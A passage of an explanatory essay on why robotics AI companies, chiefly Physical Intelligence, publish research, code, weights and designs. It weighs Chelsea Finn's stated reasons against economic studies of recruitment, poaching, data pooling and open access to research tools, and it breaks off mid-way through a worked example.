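# Why robotics companies publish their research, and how that changes as their products near the market

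## What robotics labs publish, and the reasons they give

Companies that develop general-purpose software for robots often publish much of their research years before they have anything to sell. They release papers, code, trained models and sometimes robot designs, and their competitors can use most of it. Chelsea Finn, a Stanford professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave her company's reasons on 20 March 2025 in *The Robotics Revolution, with Physical Intelligence’s Cofounder Chelsea Finn*, an episode of the technology podcast No Priors. The interviewer, Elad Gil, had asked whether the company would release open models over the long term or eventually keep its models to itself.

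Finn answered that the company had been "quite open". It had released some of its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), described its methods in technical papers, and given robot designs to hardware companies. Finn said this sometimes shocks people, who ask about intellectual property and confidentiality, but that the openness was deliberate.

Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley founded Physical Intelligence in 2024 to build AI software that runs on other makers' robots (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Investors valued it at $11.5 billion earlier in 2026, and by late October it was negotiating a new funding round at about $20 billion. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that it had no revenue yet.

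### What there is to copy

Physical Intelligence builds robot foundation models. Each is a single large model trained on data from many robots and tasks, and developers can adapt it to new ones. Sergey Levine, another co-founder, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such models "could in principle control any robot to perform any task". Robotics companies used to focus on a single application, and according to Finn, they tended to get stuck there.

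Most of these systems are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *π0* (2024), the paper on Physical Intelligence's first model, describes how one is built. Image encoders turn the camera images into the same numerical form as words, so that the language model at the base of the system can process both together. An added part, the "action expert", then produces a short sequence of upcoming movements by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them over several steps towards movements that fit the scene and the instruction.

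The model's base has already learned from images and text on the internet. Finn described an earlier result in which a robot could follow an instruction to pass a Coke can to Taylor Swift, although Swift appeared nowhere in the robot's own data. But two Physical Intelligence researchers explain in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that the internet holds no free data on robot actions, so they have to create it. They do this mostly by recording robots while people steer them by remote control. The public models in *openpi*, the company's online repository, learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data, or about five years of full-time work for one operator at 2,000 hours a year.

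A competitor could want a lab's recipe (the choices of data, architecture and training steps that produce a model), its robot data, or its finished weights. Disclosure means any release that outsiders can learn from or reuse, and some forms share much more of this than others.

### From a video to a blueprint

Outsiders learn least from demonstration videos. A video shows that a robot can do a task, which is useful to know in a field with so many failed attempts, but it shows nothing of the method and little about reliability. In *Andrew Ng and Chelsea Finn on AI and Robotics*, Finn pointed out that viewers often don't see what happens when someone moves a block or starts the robot from a slightly different position. Videos can also mislead viewers about a robot's speed unless the company labels the playback speed. Physical Intelligence does so in the videos that accompany *Frontier Models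 for Every Robot* (2026), which show a wheel loader filling a truck at double speed and a two-armed robot smoothing the edges of spacers at normal speed.

A blog post adds an outline of the method and a few numbers. In its announcement of the π0 release, Physical Intelligence (2025) reported that 1 to 20 hours of data had been enough to adapt the model to a variety of tasks. A competitor can use that to estimate how much data a new task would need and decide whether the approach is worth trying, but would still be far from building the model.

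A paper gives competitors much of the method. The π0 researchers also trained a comparison model without the internet-trained base, and such results show rivals which parts of the design matter. A capable team can work from papers alone to some extent. The developer of *openpi (pi0.6 Custom Version)* modified Physical Intelligence's public code using the company's papers on two later models, π0.5 and π0.6. But readers still lack the robot data, and Camerani, Rotolo and Grassano (2018) write in *Do firms publish?* that publication does not guarantee replication, because some techniques depend on tacit knowledge, know-how that a paper does not convey.

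Code removes much of the guesswork, because a program won't run without the dozens of small settings that a paper can leave out. But it matters which code a company releases. The 2025 release of π0 included programs for running the model and for fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data for a particular robot or task. Someone who had those programs but no trained model would have to start with an untrained one.

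The largest step is to publish a model's weights under a licence that lets anyone download them, which gives outsiders the product of all that data collection without collecting anything themselves. *Pi0.5 HSR V1*, posted by the user ashley77 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes adapting Physical Intelligence's π0.5 to a different robot, using 70,000 recorded episodes picked from 2.5 million. The training took about 21 hours on two Nvidia H100 chips. Engineers at the chip maker Intel split the same model across two processors on one Intel chip and measured it against Nvidia's computers for robots. Neither project needs access to Physical Intelligence's own machines, and the company cannot take weights back once people have downloaded them.

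Releasing a model's weights does not give others a working product. Physical Intelligence developed the π0 model for its own robots, which differ from the ones most laboratories use, and it warned people downloading it that "π0 may or may not work for you".

Data would reveal more than weights do. A rival could train any model on the recordings, including future designs, and could see which tasks and situations the company chose to record. Physical Intelligence has been more careful with its data. It trained π0 on data from seven of its own robot platforms and from OXE, a public collection that many laboratories pooled. Its 2025 release announcement lists code, weights and examples but no recordings from its own robots, though the company says there that it hopes others will share "larger and more exciting datasets". Economists call this practice of releasing some parts of the work, or older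 versions, and keeping the rest back "selective disclosure".

A hardware design belongs at the far end of the ranking because a manufacturer can build and sell a machine from it. The ranking is loose here, since a drawing of a robot arm reveals nothing about the model that will control it. Finn also spoke of giving designs to hardware companies, which is narrower than publishing them. A company that sells only software loses little by sharing designs and gains more robots that can run its models.

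A hosted service, or API, falls outside this ranking because customers can use the model without the company disclosing anything. On 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of such a service. Developers upload their data, fine-tune the company's latest models on machines it manages, and send requests over a network while their robots work. The weights stay on the company's computers. Developers could record the model's outputs and train an imitation on them, but they would have to do that work themselves. The company says in its announcement that it learns how to improve its models from the way people use them. Robots that use a hosted model need a reliable connection, and some early users had trouble with theirs.

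### Finn's argument in three premises

Finn gave Gil three reasons for openness. In the order of the interview, they come to this:

1. The field is young and the world has to be ready for it. Models and robots should be far better in one to three years, and by then the company wants sturdier robots on the market and people who know how to use such models.
2. The best researchers and engineers want to work where they get credit for their ideas and can discuss them openly, and the company needs the best people to solve the problem.
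3. The main risk is that nobody solves the problem. Finn was "not really worried about competitors".

The conclusion is that a company in this position should publish. Readiness and recruitment are benefits, while the remark about competitors concerns the cost, and the argument depends heavily on that remark. Economists have long worried that publication creates spillovers, which are benefits that others, including rivals, get from a company's research without paying for it. If the most likely outcome is that no company gets a general robot model to work, spillovers cost almost nothing, because there will be no sales for a rival to take.

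Finn had reason to be pessimistic. Robotics has a long record of failures and leaves very little room for error. A gripper that stops just short of an object has failed, however good the rest of its movement was, while a program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem. Training data is also hard to collect, and anything that involves hardware is difficult.

But Finn never answered the long-term part of Gil's question, and the reasons don't settle it. Suppose the same company is a year from selling a robot model that customers want. The problem now looks solvable, so the danger that nobody solves it has mostly gone, and a competitor with a copy has become the larger threat. Hardware makers and engineers have had years to prepare, so another release does less to make the world ready. Only the researchers' wish for credit is much the same. The argument therefore holds only while the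 company is pre-commercial, a condition Finn left unstated. A pre-commercial company has no product that brings in significant revenue, whatever investors think the company is worth.

The company's other public statements fit this reading. Finn described the field as "really just the beginning". *Physical Intelligence*, the venture firm Peak XV's summary of a talk by chief executive Karol Hausman and his colleague Michael Equi, describes releasing the models early as the "highest-upside move" available to them. The summary mentions this advantage only for early release.

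A company's distance from the market is also partly its own choice. Finn told Gil that the company was concentrating on the long-term problem and didn't know where the first applications would be. Hausman made a similar argument in an interview with The Generalist, which wrote in its summary that success depends on resisting commercial pressure to specialize. Delaying sales also extends the period in which openness does a company little harm, for as long as its investors are willing to fund the wait.

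### The reasons Finn left out

Finn's answer is a founder's account of their own company, and a public promise of openness also helps with recruiting, so an independent list of motives is a useful check. In *Why do firms publish?*, Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 studies of companies that publish scientific papers. They searched the full texts sentence by sentence for motives, found them in 95 of the studies, and sorted them into five incentives.

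| Incentive | Share of the 164 studies that discuss it | In Finn's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to outside knowledge and resources | 35.4% | In part |
| Attracting and keeping researchers | 33.5% | Yes |
| Building the firm's reputation | 26.8% | No |
| Supporting its patent and secrecy strategy | 20.7% | No |
| Supporting commercialization | 17.1% | No |

The percentages measure how often scholars discuss an incentive, not how strongly it influences companies, and one study can count towards several rows. The evidence is also only indirectly relevant to robotics. Most of the studies of individual firms looked at a single industry, often pharmaceuticals, biotechnology or chemicals, and few looked at small companies. The studies also concern journal articles, which large firms commonly publish. Camerani and colleagues found that 84% of the 2,500 companies in their worldwide sample of top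 research spenders had contributed to at least one publication between 2011 and 2015. Giving away a trained model or a robot design goes well beyond publishing an article, and the review barely covers it.

Finn's point about researchers matches the review almost exactly, but the two agree less closely on outside knowledge. Rotolo and colleagues describe companies that publish so that academics will share unpublished results with them or take up problems the companies can't afford to study. Finn spoke of supporting the community and benefiting later and indirectly, through better robots and more skilled users. Finn's company sought outside knowledge more directly in its 2025 announcement, asking everyone who tried π0 to send feedback that could guide its future work.

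The largest omission is reputation, particularly with investors. Rotolo and colleagues cite evidence that publishing papers is a cheaper way than patenting for small firms and start-ups to get investors' attention. A company with an $11.5 billion valuation and no revenue depends on that attention. Bloomberg's sources, as Dina relays them, said the hosted service had raised investors' interest in the new round, which suggests that investors respond to what the company shows them, although the service is a product and not a paper. If this motive matters, Physical Intelligence would have a reason to publish even if Finn were wrong about competitors, and a reason to prefer impressive results to useful ones.

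Finn mentioned intellectual property only as a question that surprised listeners raise. The review lists it as a separate motive for publishing, because a published invention is no longer new, so a rival can't patent it. In 1994 the drug company Merck put human gene sequence data into the public domain, which kept others from gaining exclusive rights to genes it might need for its own medicines. A robotics company could publish a training method for the same reason, although nothing in Finn's answer suggests that Physical Intelligence does.

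Finn's silence on commercialization is easy to explain in a company with nothing to sell, but companies don't necessarily become less open as a product nears the market. They also publish to advertise, to support claims about quality and, in industries such as pharmaceuticals, to satisfy regulators. By October 2026, Physical Intelligence had already begun to use its earlier releases to advertise. When it announced its hosted service, it described the open models π0 and π0.5 as a promising foundation for developers, then noted that adapting them takes computing power and data pipelines that are hard to set up, and offered the service as the solution. A company that publishes to advertise has more reason to release evidence that its product works than instructions for building one.

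## How publishing helps a lab recruit and keep researchers

Finn's second premise was that the best researchers prefer open employers. Studies of scientists' job choices support this for many researchers, most strongly for the most able, but a large minority would give up publishing without asking for anything in return. Publishing also helps competitors identify researchers to hire. Even where the premise holds, it gives a company a reason to publish papers, but not necessarily to give away trained models.

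### Why a researcher might prefer an open lab

Some researchers want science to advance and other people to use their results, and they would choose an employer that publishes its research even if publishing did nothing for their careers.

Some researchers want a reputation that they can take to their next job. A future employer can read a paper and see who wrote it, but can't see work that stayed inside a company. According to Business Insider, Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, said in late 2016 that "the currency of the career as a scientist is the intellectual impact", and that a company which forbids its scientists to talk about their work basically ruins their careers. Facebook's AI laboratory required its researchers to publish.

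A paper can also attract people who don't want to publish, because it shows them how good the team is. The review by Rotolo and colleagues traces this idea to a 1995 article by Hicks, who argued that firms use papers to signal their unpublished knowledge. A candidate who reads a strong paper on robot learning can guess that the team knows much more than it wrote down, and that joining the team would be a good way to learn it.

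Researchers' reasons for wanting to publish affect how they behave later. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, consider scientists who accept lower pay in return for the right to publish. The employer keeps the saving if these scientists care about open science, but those who are building a reputation may ask for much more money in a few years or leave. Patents can partly replace papers for a scientist who mainly wants the respect of colleagues, but not for one who wants results to be open. Someone who joined because the team was good might not mind if the lab stopped publishing, as long as the good people stayed.

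### What scientists give up in order to publish

If researchers value the right to publish, they should be willing to accept lower pay for it. This is hard to test because the strongest scientists tend to get both the highest salaries and the most offers from employers that do serious research.

Comparing average salaries can hide a pay cut for researchers who want to publish. Suppose a strong scientist has two offers of $130,000 from companies that allow publishing and one of $145,000 from a company that doesn't. A weaker scientist has one offer of $90,000 with publishing and two of $100,000 without. Both would have to take a pay cut to publish, but across all six offers, the jobs with publishing pay more on average, about $116,700 compared with $115,000.

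Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, solved this by comparing offers to the same person. Many scientists hold several job offers before they accept one, and Stern gathered data on the offers that postdoctoral biologists had received. In its simplest form, the method treats each offer as

pay = a + b × P + e

Here *a*, which economists call a researcher fixed effect, is everything about the scientist that employers can see and will pay for. *P* is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't, and *e* covers whatever else differs between the offers. We want to estimate *b*, the effect of publishing on pay. If we subtract one of a scientist's offers from another, *a* disappears because it is the same in both.

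Stern found a negative *b*, meaning that for a given scientist, the more science-oriented jobs paid less. The result held when Stern looked only at offers from outside academia, so it isn't just because universities pay less than companies. It depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person, as the invented example suggests.

The comparison controls for differences between people but not between jobs. A company that lets its scientists publish may also give them better colleagues or more say over what they work on, in which case they accept lower pay for all of these benefits together. The sample also consisted of biologists who had several job offers around 2000, whose choices were very different from those of robotics researchers deciding between AI companies with billions of dollars to spend.

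### How much the preference varies

Stern's result is an average, but companies hire individuals, so Sauermann and Roach asked scientists directly. For *The Price of Silence*, they surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists and asked for the lowest salary each would accept in several industrial research jobs. The jobs differed only in their publishing rules, so other features of the jobs could not explain differences in the salaries. The drawback is that the jobs were imaginary, and respondents did not have to live on the salaries they named.

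Scientists surveyed about the right to publish differed widely in how much they valued it, and some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. According to Simeth and Raffo (2013), in *What makes companies pursue an open science strategy?*, about 20% of the life scientists placed no monetary value on the right to publish, and the share rose to over 30% among those who clearly preferred a career in industry. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, found a similar pattern among more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. A few would not give up publishing at almost any price, while over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for free.

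This counts against Finn's premise, since robotics companies hire from the group that cares least about publishing. But Finn's claim was about the best researchers, and the surveys support it. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, and those who trained at top institutions, wanted more money before they would stop publishing. Self-rated ability is a weak measure, but the result for top institutions doesn't depend on it. Candidates who cared a lot about money would stop publishing for less.

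Companies that let researchers publish still have to pay more for able scientists. In an earlier working paper with almost the same title, *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2011) found that able scientists expect higher pay than others whether or not they can publish. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an average candidate would take $200,000 at either kind of lab, while a very good one would take $300,000 at an open lab and $360,000 at a secretive one. The open lab still pays $100,000 more for the very good candidate than for the average one, but it avoids the extra $60,000 that the secretive lab would have to pay.

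Secrecy makes it harder to hire researchers. A company that needs many competent people can avoid most of this difficulty by hiring those who don't mind secrecy, but a company that needs a handful of exceptional researchers can't. Physical Intelligence says it needs exceptional researchers because, according to Finn, the problem it is working on might go unsolved without the best people.

The founders' backgrounds may also help explain Physical Intelligence's openness. Simeth and Raffo cite a study by Ding, who found that biotechnology start-ups were more likely to adopt open science when their founders had strong scientific backgrounds. Several of Physical Intelligence's founders came from universities. They may have chosen openness partly because they like it, and then attracted colleagues who like it too.

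### Apple's change of policy in 2016

Apple went from secrecy to publishing within a few months, and it gave hiring as the reason. It had traditionally treated its research breakthroughs as valuable intellectual property and kept them to itself. The Christian Science Monitor's *Apple's AI team publishes its first research paper* (2016) reported that Apple's main rivals, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM, had been sharing AI research for some time, and that the company's secrecy had begun to put off leading researchers. In November 2016 LeCun said that the closed approach could make it harder for Apple to hire the best people in AI. LeCun was recruiting from the same pool, so he had an interest in spreading this view. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had also linked openness to recruitment in an email earlier that year.

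On 6 December 2016, Russ Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told a meeting at the NIPS machine-learning conference in Barcelona that the company's researchers would start to publish. According to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016), he said the goal was to attract and keep top talent. Apple began cautiously. Salakhutdinov announced the change with a single slide, at a meeting that Feldman's *Apple’s Covert Machine Learning Strategy Takes a Step Out of the Shadows* (2016) described as invitation-only. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) raised the question of whether the policy would cover many of Apple's findings or only those it considered safe to disclose.

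The first paper appeared before the end of the month. In it, Ashish Shrivastava and colleagues described how to train image-recognition software on computer-generated pictures, which come already labeled, and how to use real photographs to make those pictures more realistic. The technique is useful, and publishing it revealed nothing about any Apple product.

The case is good evidence that Apple's managers believed secrecy was driving researchers away. Apple was unusually secretive, but they decided the losses were large enough to justify a change. Managers can judge this better than outsiders because they see which candidates turn them down.

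Apple's change of policy is much weaker evidence that publishing improved its hiring. Testing that would mean comparing the people who joined before and after the change with those who would have joined anyway, and Apple was changing other things at the same time. It had recently recruited Salakhutdinov and bought two AI start-ups. The date of the change is also unclear. Reisinger (2016), in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*, noted that the researchers had submitted their paper for review on 15 November, three weeks before the announcement. Apple also hired Salakhutdinov while it was still known for secrecy. Perhaps he came on the understanding that the policy would change, in which case the example supports LeCun, but otherwise it shows that a secretive company could hire a prominent academic.

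Apple's experience is only a partial guide for robotics start-ups, for two reasons. Apple made its money from phones and computers, so publishing a paper on synthetic images put very little revenue at risk. A company whose only product is a robot model risks more by publishing how to train one. Apple was also more secretive than its competitors, and secrecy hurts recruiting most when other employers let researchers publish. If several large employers restrict publishing, as Google DeepMind has since done, candidates who insist on it have fewer places to go. Secrecy then does less harm to a company's recruiting, and the companies that still publish stand out more.

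### Can high pay buy out the preference?

If researchers accept lower pay in exchange for the right to publish, a rich enough company can pay them more to give it up, and AI companies have become very rich. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publication records to US Census data on jobs and earnings. The top-earning 1% of those in industry made about $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Top academics' earnings rose from $301,000 to $392,000 over the same period, so the gap grew about fivefold. The data end before the bidding for AI researchers in 2025 and 2026, by which time Reuters was describing a "superstar" market.

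Many researchers have accepted publishing less in exchange for higher pay. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia, and they wrote 65% fewer papers a year. They also produced far more patents, which fits the suggestion in *The Price of Silence* that patents can substitute for papers.

We can't tell from these figures how much researchers value being able to publish. The movers also got computing power that universities couldn't match, and some may have moved for that. They became 30 percentage points less likely to publish a paper, but the data don't cover employers' publishing rules, so it isn't clear how many had to stop and how many turned to other work. The data also don't distinguish researchers who turned down such offers because they wanted to publish from other academics who stayed.

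The cost of keeping research secret depends on whether researchers want a fixed sum or a share of their salary for giving up publishing. If a good researcher wants an extra $60,000 a year whatever the salary, that adds only about 3% for a company paying $1.94 million. If the researcher wants 20% more, it adds $388,000. Stern's biologists and the doctoral candidates in the surveys earned too little to show which is true at this level of pay. My guess is that the amount is closer to a fixed sum for people who simply like being open, and closer to a share of salary for people who see papers as a route to a better job.

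High salaries may even make publishing more attractive to junior researchers who hope to earn them. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared people whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. When jobs at those firms pay millions, a paper that improves the odds of getting one is worth more than it used to be, so a junior researcher who hopes for such an offer has good reason to start at a lab that publishes. The incentive weakens after the move, and the researchers who reached the top firms went on to publish less.

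Start-ups usually pay partly in shares, and an engineer whose shares are valuable only if the company sells a successful product has a personal reason to keep its best methods from rivals. At its present valuation, Physical Intelligence can probably compete on pay far better than it could in 2024, and its staff have more to lose from a leak. Both changes make openness less important to its recruiting, though it could still be the deciding factor for a candidate with several similar offers.

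### Papers also tell rivals whom to hire

Researchers are drawn to open labs by the reputation they can build there, but that reputation also makes it easier for them to leave. In *Reveal or Conceal?*, Wu (2023) matched more than 40,000 LinkedIn profiles of computer science PhDs to their papers and patent applications. Among industry researchers outside six top employers (Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Apple), those with a new paper and no related patent application were 3.5 percentage points more likely to change employer in the next year than similar coworkers without a paper, an increase of 27%. Their chance of joining one of the six was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 51%.

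For a lab where twenty people publish in a given year, 3.5 points comes to less than one extra departure. But even one departure can matter in a start-up that depends on a few exceptional people, because one of them may be worth more than several ordinary hires, and the company also loses what that person knows.

Wu also found that an employer can hold on to researchers for as long as it knows something about their work that outsiders don't. About a quarter of industry papers have a matching patent application, and these tend to be the better papers. US patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, so at first only the employer knows which papers have one. During the first year, researchers whose papers had a matching application were less likely to leave than those whose papers didn't, presumably because their employers knew their value and paid to keep them. Once the applications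 became public, the pattern reversed, and these researchers were 35% more likely than the others to move to a top firm.

But Wu compared coworkers, so we can't tell from the finding that those with papers leave more often whether an open lab loses more people than a secretive one. A secretive lab's researchers are harder for rivals to find, but some of them will leave because they can't publish.

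*Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) addresses the worry about poaching more directly, using papers by US public companies from 1990 to 2012. A simple comparison would mislead, because good papers attract more citations and companies may want to keep their authors anyway. Shvadron instead relied on the fact that journals group papers into issues more or less at random. A paper that happened to share an issue with famous authors got more readers, and so more citations, than an equally good paper in an issue without them. Using only these chance differences in citations, Shvadron found that companies kept more of their researchers when outside scientists built on their papers.

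Shvadron suggests that attention makes researchers stay because research done outside the company gives them more to build on, so they are more productive at the company. Attention also shows managers whose research is good, which managers often can't judge themselves. Shvadron quotes a former Google Brain employee who claimed that Google for a time linked researchers' promotions to outside recognition.

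The two results are compatible. Publishing a paper makes a researcher easier to poach, but it also gives the employer more reason to keep that researcher if others build on the work. A robotics lab can expect some of both effects. Shvadron found larger benefits in young fields, which fits robotics, but also where the company owned patents and had strong research of its own. The companies in the sample were established public firms that could afford to reward the people they wanted to keep. The accident the study relied on also worked only while scientists read whole journal issues, and researchers no longer find robotics papers that way.

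A company can benefit when its scientists leave for competitors, according to a study of the 55 largest pharmaceutical firms summarized by ESMT Berlin, a business school. More than 8,200 of the 130,000 scientists in the study moved from one firm to another. The researchers looked at research alliances, which drug companies use to share the cost of development, so a robotics start-up with few such alliances has less to gain.

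### How secretive companies hire

A secretive robotics company can still hire well. It can choose from the roughly one-third of industry-minded candidates who would give up publishing without extra pay, and offer a few of the others the higher salary they would want. It can also buy a start-up to get a whole team at once, as Apple did while it was still secretive. And it saves the time its researchers would have spent writing papers and answering reviewers. Simeth and Raffo also mention a risk that scientists at companies that publish may put too much effort into publishable research and too little into turning it into products.

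Secretive employers have another advantage in robotics, because the work needs machines and data that few universities can afford. A researcher who wants to train a model on thousands of hours of robot recordings may agree not to publish in order to get access to them. Demonstration videos give researchers a little credit, since a job candidate can see that the team has achieved something. But most of that credit goes to the company, and a future employer can't tell from a video who solved the hard part.

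The evidence for robotics companies is indirect. Stern studied scientists in other fields, as did Sauermann and Roach, and the large studies of computer scientists follow people into top technology firms more than into robotics start-ups. A better test would compare robotics companies of similar size and wealth that differ in openness, and ask which candidates turned each of them down. Companies know who turned them down but have little reason to share it. Public statements from people who join or leave would be of limited help, because few researchers will say publicly that they left for the money.

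### What a company has to release

A lab that needs to publish in order to hire can still choose what it publishes. In *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed studied how US companies make this choice, using 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million AI publications. Companies that recruited harder published more, mainly in the fields where they were hiring. But the additional papers were less valuable commercially, because the companies let their scientists publish while withholding work they could sell.

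Recruiting gives a company reason to publish selectively rather than release everything. A researcher needs a paper with their name on it that other experts respect, and releasing the weights of the company's best model adds little to that. Weights do let candidates test the team's work, and a graduate student who has spent a year adapting π0 is a better prospect than one who has only read about it. But an older model serves that purpose almost as well.

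For this reason, the premise about researchers holds for longer than Finn's remark about competitors. A company can keep publishing after it starts to sell a product, as long as its papers don't explain how to make the model it sells. This is hardest on the people who work on that model. They do the company's most valuable research, can say the least about it, and are the people rivals would most like to hire. Unless the company lets them publish once the work no longer needs to be secret, it will have to rely on pay to keep them.

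## How publishing speeds up the field, and what the publisher gets back

Besides hiring, Finn gave another reason for openness: the world has to get ready for general-purpose robots, and publishing helps. For this to justify publishing, it has to speed up the whole field, and the publisher has to gain enough from that to make up for what it gives up. There is decent evidence that openness leads to more research, though most of it comes from outside robotics. There is much less evidence that the publisher gains, since companies that publish nothing also benefit from a faster field.

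A company that publishes its models can benefit when engineers learn to use them, outsiders test them and fix faults, and hardware makers build robots that suit them. Its own researchers can also learn from what other people do with the models.

### One model from 34 labs' data

In 2023 most robotics labs worked alone, each collecting data for a few tasks on its own robot and tuning a model on that data. Levine and colleagues, many of them then at Google DeepMind, asked 33 other labs to donate recordings they had finished with. In exchange, they offered to train one model on all the recordings and share it with the labs. Levine described this in Heater's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), a podcast interview, and doubted that any of the labs had thought very deeply about the request.

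In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 labs, with more than a million recordings of 22 types of robot. To train on data from such different machines, they took one camera view from each dataset and described every movement with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its angle and one for how far it was open. They did not match the robots any further, so the same seven numbers could make two of them move quite differently.

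Levine remembers the shared model succeeding about 50% more often, on average, than whatever each lab had developed, which was surprising because the labs had spent a long time tuning their own systems. The paper reports the same figure for a narrower comparison, covering five test settings in which the lab had little data, such as routing cables and opening doors. The shared model won in four of them. The 50% is a relative gain, like a rise from 40% to 60%. The researchers also trained the same network on each lab's data alone, and the pooled version beat that by 50% too, so the gain came from the other labs' data and not from a better design.

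Labs that already had plenty of data gained less. These are the success rates in the three tests of that kind:

| Test | Small model, local data only | Small model, pooled data | Large model, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

The small model got worse with pooled data, apparently because 35 million parameters were too few to learn from such varied data. The large model, with 55 billion parameters, had also learned from images and text on the internet, so the table can't show how much of its advantage came from the other labs' robot data.

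In a cleaner test, Google's robot attempted tasks that appeared only in recordings of the WidowX arm. A large model trained on Google's own robot data succeeded 27% of the time. The same model trained on the pooled data succeeded 76% of the time, or 43% when the researchers removed the WidowX recordings. The pooled data therefore helped Google a great deal with tasks it had never recorded, but hardly at all with tasks its robot already knew.

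The organizers also benefited, by learning which direction to pursue. Levine said the result was a big part of the impetus for starting Physical Intelligence, because it suggested that a general model could beat specialized ones. The donors received a model to experiment with, but the organizers were selective about what they released. The paper's list of public resources includes the data and the small model but not the large one, which ran on a cloud service during the tests.

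### Why pooling matters less now

Levine no longer thinks pooling academic data would help a company like Physical Intelligence much. In the May 2026 interview with Heater, he said that a few companies now collect so much data that all the public datasets combined would be small by comparison. He thought pooling would have been very reasonable a few years earlier. Levine also argued that collecting real-world data is no harder than building a house or a bridge, though it looks impossibly expensive to a university lab.

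If Levine is right, a company can't expect to get data in return for publishing its models, though Physical Intelligence still hoped to in 2025. Levine has some incentive to make the company's private data sound hard to match, but the claim is plausible, since companies can hire people to operate robots all day and universities mostly can't.

Outside data can still add variety. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, one of the company's later models, π0.7, loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, but only when a person coached it step by step. The company searched its training data for anything similar and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some recordings from DROID, a public dataset made with a single type of arm in many places. In the DROID recordings, a robot opens an air fryer drawer and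 puts a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence considers this quite different from the sweet potato task, while The Decoder considers it very close. Either way, the public dataset helped to cover a situation that the company's own data barely included.

The π0.7 model also makes uneven data more useful. Its developers labeled each recording with its quality and speed, so that the model could learn from slow or clumsy attempts without copying them. Adding more low-quality data kept improving the model when it had these labels, but made it worse when it didn't. Recordings from strangers vary a lot in quality, so this technique should make them more valuable.

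The larger threat to this kind of benefit is that future data may come from robots at work, as Levine expects. With a million of them, he said, the problem would be choosing which data to throw out. But when people download a model, the company that trained it gets no data back unless they choose to send it. If data from robots at work becomes the most valuable kind, a company has reason to prefer a hosted service, where it can see how people use the model.

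### The mice that DuPont opened up

The best measurements of how openness affects later research come from other fields. One concerns Cre-lox and Onco mice, two families of genetically engineered mice used in medical research. The chemical company DuPont controlled the licences, restricted academics' use of the mice and claimed rights over later discoveries made with them. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that gave academics a free licence and dropped those claims. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository, would supply the mice.

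The agreements made a good natural experiment because they opened up hundreds of existing mice at once, whether or not a particular mouse was promising. In a 2008 draft of *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues counted how often other scientists cited 2,223 papers each year, each of which had introduced a new mouse. About a tenth of the papers described mice that the agreements covered, and the rest, which described other kinds of mice, served as the comparison group.

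Interest in any paper fades, so we have to measure the effect of the agreements against comparison papers. Suppose citations to a typical comparison paper fall from 20 a year to 10 as it ages, while citations to a DuPont mouse paper fall from 20 to 12. The DuPont paper then has 20% more citations than we would expect without the agreement. Using a more careful version of this method, Murray and colleagues estimated an increase of 21%. The increase was 15% up to 2003 and 32% from 2004 to 2006. The overall estimate changed as they revised the paper, so it's best to treat it as approximate.

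Most of the extra citations came from researchers and institutions that had not used the mouse before, and the papers covered more varied topics. The published version, *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), also found no decline in the creation of new mice, a risk if people can't control the research tools they make.

I expect this effect to go in the same direction for robot models. Like an engineered mouse, a trained model is expensive to create, much cheaper to reproduce, and useful in experiments its creators never thought of. The effect is probably smaller, though, because a researcher who downloads a robot model also needs a robot.

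The study measured what the field did with the mice, not what DuPont got in return. DuPont had kept its restrictions for years and changed them only after pressure and negotiation, which suggests that it didn't expect to profit from the extra research. It also gave the free licence to academics, and only 2.5% of the citing papers had no author from a public institution, so the study shows almost nothing about what happens when competitors get the same access.

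### When a company should want outsiders to explore

The draft by Murray and colleagues also describes a model, from earlier work by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, of when research is better done by academics than by a company. Academics accept lower pay in exchange for choosing their own problems. A company can make its researchers follow the most practical path, but it has to pay them more for giving up that choice.

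Suppose a product worth $100 million needs two successful research steps, and each step has a 50% chance of working if the team takes the practical path. A team of academics costs $10 million per step and prefers the practical path 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it would want $30 million in compensation for taking that path, so the company has to offer $6 million extra, or $16 million per step.

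- **The last step.** The company expects 0.5 × 100 − 16 = $34 million. Academics would produce 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 = $30 million, so the company should do the work itself.
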